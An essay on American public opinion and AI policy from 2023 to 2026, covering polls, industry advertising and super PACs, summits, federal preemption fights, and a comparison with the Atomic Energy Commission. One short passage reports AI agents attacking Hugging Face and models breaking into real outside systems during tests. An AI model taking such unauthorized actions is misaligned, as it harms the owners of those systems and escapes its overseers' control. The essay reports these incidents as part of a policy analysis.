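Competition with China is a more specific reason to hurry, and people care about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, but 81% also said safety should come before innovation, so at least half of respondents must hold both views. When Fox News asked voters to choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, slightly fewer than half of adults rated competing with China as very or extremely important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

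Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI than on most issues. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to protect workers, promote innovation and keep AI under human control.

### A jump in 2023, then two opposite trends

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table gives the percentage who say it does, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

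| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 52 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between 2022, when the figure was 38%, and 2023, before *Machines of Loving Grace* and most of the industry's advertising. In 2023, millions of people first tried ChatGPT and hundreds of researchers and executives signed public warnings about AI, so either the product or the warnings could have caused the jump.

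Overall concern has hardly changed since then. Promises of AI's benefits may have had no effect, or they may have prevented a rise in concern due to job fears and electricity prices.

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. These changes cancel out in the average, which has stayed steady. Pew surveyed 3,488 people in 2026, so chance is unlikely to explain changes that large.

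Jobs are a plausible reason for the first change. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But that share also rose slightly among people aged 50 to 64, from 69% to 72%, so jobs can't explain why they became less concerned. Television advertising is a doubtful explanation too, because people over 65 watch the most television and their concern fell by only two points.

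Other polls show opinion of AI getting worse. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In the Rutgers polling, the share who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, and only the Democratic Party and Iran rated worse among the subjects polled (Fortune, 2026).

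### The publicity campaigns

Most of the industry's advertising has sold products. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft spent $382.8 million on television advertisements for AI in 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Fortune favors the lobbyists* (2026). Those four companies and Anthropic spent another $266 million between January 1 and April 20, 2026 (Marketing Brew, 2026). In one Google advertisement, shown during the Super Bowl, a mother and son used its AI to picture their new home. Such advertisements promote small household benefits, so they provide little evidence of how people would react to a vision of cured diseases and fast growth.

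A second set of campaigns asked for particular policies. The biggest network, Leading the Future, works through super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Group | Backers | Money | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for America | TechNet, an association of technology executives | $25 million | Public appreciation of AI's benefits |
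| Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future | Not disclosed | At least $10 million | Federal rules that override state laws |
| Innovation Council | Not disclosed | $100 million | Support for President Trump's AI agenda, including one federal rulebook |
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and others | More than $140 million with its affiliates | Light regulation and one federal rulebook |
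| Public First | Anthropic and others | At least $20 million from Anthropic, to a related nonprofit | Stronger safeguards |

AI for America comes closest to publicizing an abundance vision. Its first advertisement, "What If", showed AI helping to solve "the most significant challenges of our time" while stressing responsible development, according to TechNet's *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*. "Responsible development" is about as undemanding a condition as Amodei's "carefully wielded".

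Build American AI paired its promotion of AI's benefits with a request for fewer rules. The heads of Leading the Future promised to "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The campaign would also press for federal regulation instead of state rules, which the industry feared would go too far. In November 2025 the group put $10 million into persuading Congress to override state laws (Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025)). The Innovation Council, run by a former White House aide, asks for the same thing and grades lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI priorities, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. So the critics are right that some people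 publicize AI's benefits to get fewer rules, but whether this works is a separate question.

The companies have also tried giving people benefits directly. J.B. Branch, of the consumer group Public Citizen, lists three examples in *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (2026): a Meta academy to train tradespeople, an Anthropic fellowship that places young people in nonprofits, and an OpenAI and Microsoft program to train teachers. Branch calls these efforts a rehabilitation campaign that can't repair years of broken promises.

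### What the money achieved

Consumer reaction to the AI advertisements in the 2026 Super Bowl was "sharply negative," according to Marketing Brew, although some surveys found growing belief in the benefits of AI tools. Neither finding shows how the advertisements affected support for safety rules.

Election results are no better a test. Super PACs for and against stricter AI regulation spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Their largest fight was over the Democratic primary campaign of Alex Bores, who co-wrote a New York AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between safety and speed.

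The advertisements often did not mention AI. In a Texas primary, a group in the Leading the Future network spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called its candidate a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune (2026)). He won the nomination, but this is at most evidence that a message about Trump works.

By the fall, the network had become cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The largest expenditure on a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not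 working.

The campaigns may even have helped their opponents a little by drawing attention to AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) credits industry-backed groups with making the technology "a more visible issue for voters". But data centers drew much of that attention independently of the campaigns. On election night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

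Those votes are some of the strongest evidence that Americans will give up AI's benefits, but their reason may not be safety. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which support for a new local data center fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 to the monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. When people named their biggest concern, 29% chose electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% lost jobs. Residents who block a data center because of their electricity bills may slow AI slightly without caring whether anyone solves alignment.

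### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. It opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and warned that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", so governments were publicizing the benefits even when they paid most attention to the danger.

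Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the largest increase among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

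Across the two surveys, 62% of these officials thought AI would be good for American innovation, and 72% favored regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Like the public, then, they could expect benefits and still want rules. Hatz and colleagues note that the shift followed the release of ChatGPT but say they can't rule out other causes. These were also local officials, and 52% of them felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. They may have been easier to influence than a senator with expert staff, or less exposed to lobbyists.

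Some politicians in both parties were already citing AI's benefits to argue against particular rules. When California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, he warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good." He also argued that the bill covered the wrong models. He didn't oppose AI regulation in general, and a year later he signed a different AI safety law.

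The tone had clearly changed by the Paris summit in February 2025, which the French hosts called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that restricting AI's development now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations," and that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. His speech is the clearest case of a senior official using AI's benefits to argue for less regulation.

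He may have had reasons other than visions of abundance. Three weeks earlier, a new president who disliked regulation had taken office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. Two weeks before the summit, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had wiped almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a single day. Opposition to regulation and concern about Chinese competition might have led the administration to give much the same speech even if it had no interest in benefits such as curing cancer.

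Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's final statement, but partly because it thought the text didn't deal seriously enough with national security. It soon renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute then focused less on bias and similar harms but kept testing AI for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### The argument for overriding state laws

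The Trump administration set out its AI policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025). In the introduction, it promises that winning the AI race will bring "a new golden age of human flourishing", including the discovery of new materials and chemicals. The plan makes these benefits depend on beating other countries rather than on solving alignment, which gives readers who accept it a reason to develop AI faster.

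Officials described rules as an obstacle to those benefits. Trump had signed an executive order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" in the first days of his second term. Brian Stone, then running the National Science Foundation, said that the White House's AI Action Plan "removes barriers to American innovation" and committed the country to "seizing the opportunities of AI" (GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). The plan also included sections on investing in biosecurity and on evaluating the national security risks of the most advanced models.

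The administration saw state laws as the most important barriers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee defended a revised version, which tied the restriction to $500 million in federal funding. In a summary of the proposal, they warned that America could end up "ceding its dominance in the global AI race to China" and called for investment in "American AI innovation and jobs".

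On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The vote was a good test of whether promises of jobs and innovation would weaken politicians' support for rules, and they almost completely failed to do so. But many senators were worried about children online, artists whose voices AI could copy, or Washington overruling their states, so the vote doesn't necessarily show support for protection against catastrophe.

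After Build American AI began its November campaign, Trump continued the effort to stop states from setting their own AI standards by signing an executive order. Tech Brew notes that it isn't clear whether anyone can enforce the order. The industry had wanted such a policy and paid for advertisements about it, so lobbying is an obvious explanation. But officials may have wanted the same policy from the start, in which case the advertisements gave the White House a public argument for a decision it would have made anyway.

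Another explanation is that the government was responding to benefits AI had already brought. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg, which called that spending an engine of US economic growth. Factories and construction jobs before the next election would appeal to a president even without a vision of 2035.

### The return of safety in 2026

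The incidents of the summer of 2026 made the danger harder to dismiss. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which the company's own models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had accidentally connected them to the internet. A week later, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and other company leaders supported him.

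On September 29, Trump announced an agreement with technology executives after a White House lunch. The executives accepted outside safety assessments of their models and stricter internal controls. The commitments were voluntary, and Claims Journal describes them as a substitute for new federal rules. Reuters reported in December that six companies had since agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month.

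Trump still opposed a slowdown, citing the fear that China would gain an advantage rather than the promise of cures, according to Ortutay and Sanders. His administration also continued to promise that the White House's *Lead the World in SI* would mean "cutting red tape that stifles growth". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for all AI.) So the government moved toward safety while still arguing that rules hold back prosperity.

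Congress went further, at least on paper. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the newsletter Transformer describes three major proposals that would each create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the regulator block a dangerous model but wouldn't set binding federal safety standards for companies to meet.
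- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which the House had voted to do in 2025. But none had become law by early December, and proposing a bill requires much less of a politician than passing one.

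Given the timing, the incidents are the most natural explanation for the change, and the Hugging Face story had already swayed some conservatives in focus groups (Engagious, *AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). Yet the incidents don't seem to have turned the wider public against AI. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in late September, a difference well within the margin of error. A question about daily life might miss a new fear of catastrophe, though. Most people already wanted safety rules before the break-ins. In May, nearly eight in ten voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

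The election could instead explain why the president signed a document on AI safety five weeks before the vote. Many candidates from both parties were running against the expansion of AI, mostly because of data centers and jobs. In September, 72% of Americans opposed a data center in their community, up from 65% in March. With 67% of adults disapproving of his handling of AI, the president had a political reason to sign, whether or not he was worried about rogue agents.

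### Too many causes at once

Public concern about AI in daily life stayed almost the same from 2023 through 2026, while federal policy turned away from safety and then partly back. A change in the average voter's level of concern therefore didn't cause these turns. Messages about AI's benefits could have influenced a small number of officials directly, but they can't explain both turns, because companies kept publicizing the benefits throughout 2026, when policy was moving back toward safety.

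Companies also advertise more when people dislike them, which makes it hard to judge from polls whether the advertisements work. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Marketing Brew that AI companies were running an "ad blitz to build trust" because they faced an uphill battle. If data centers and job fears raise concern about AI by 8 points in a year, and the companies' advertisements lower it by 3, concern still rises by 5 points. Someone comparing advertising budgets with the polls might conclude that the advertisements had backfired, even though they had reduced concern.

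Researchers also have no control group, because nearly every American has heard both promises and warnings about AI, often from the same executives. Nobody can rerun 2025 without DeepSeek or with a different president. Companies could partly solve this problem by running an advertisement in randomly chosen television markets and asking people in all markets the same questions about safety rules before and after. They may already do this privately to see whether their advertisements sell products. The method wouldn't work for federal decisions, because there is only one federal government to observe.

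### The agency that promoted nuclear power

The United States has once before given a government agency the job of both promoting a powerful new technology and keeping it safe. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and also licensed the stations. In a speech that year, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", an end to famine, and much longer lives as people conquered disease.

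Critics came to believe that the Atomic Energy Commission's promotion of nuclear power was weakening its regulation of safety. In public hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own nuclear experts said they doubted that the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown would work, and complained that the commission had ignored their concerns. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate agency.

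The oil embargo of 1973 offers a rival explanation here, too. It had made Congress and the president want a larger agency for energy research, and they might have reorganized the commission even without complaints about safety. The example also concerns officials with conflicting duties rather than citizens who had heard too many promises. An official responsible for the success of nuclear power had a reason to play down a faulty cooling system even if he did not believe Strauss's speech.

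That makes the comparison more relevant to the design of an AI regulator than to Amodei's opening paragraphs. All three proposals before Congress would place the new regulator in the Department of Commerce, whose main job is to help American business grow. Unless Congress protects the regulator's independence, the officials who decide whether to block a model could report to someone whose success depends on the model being sold.
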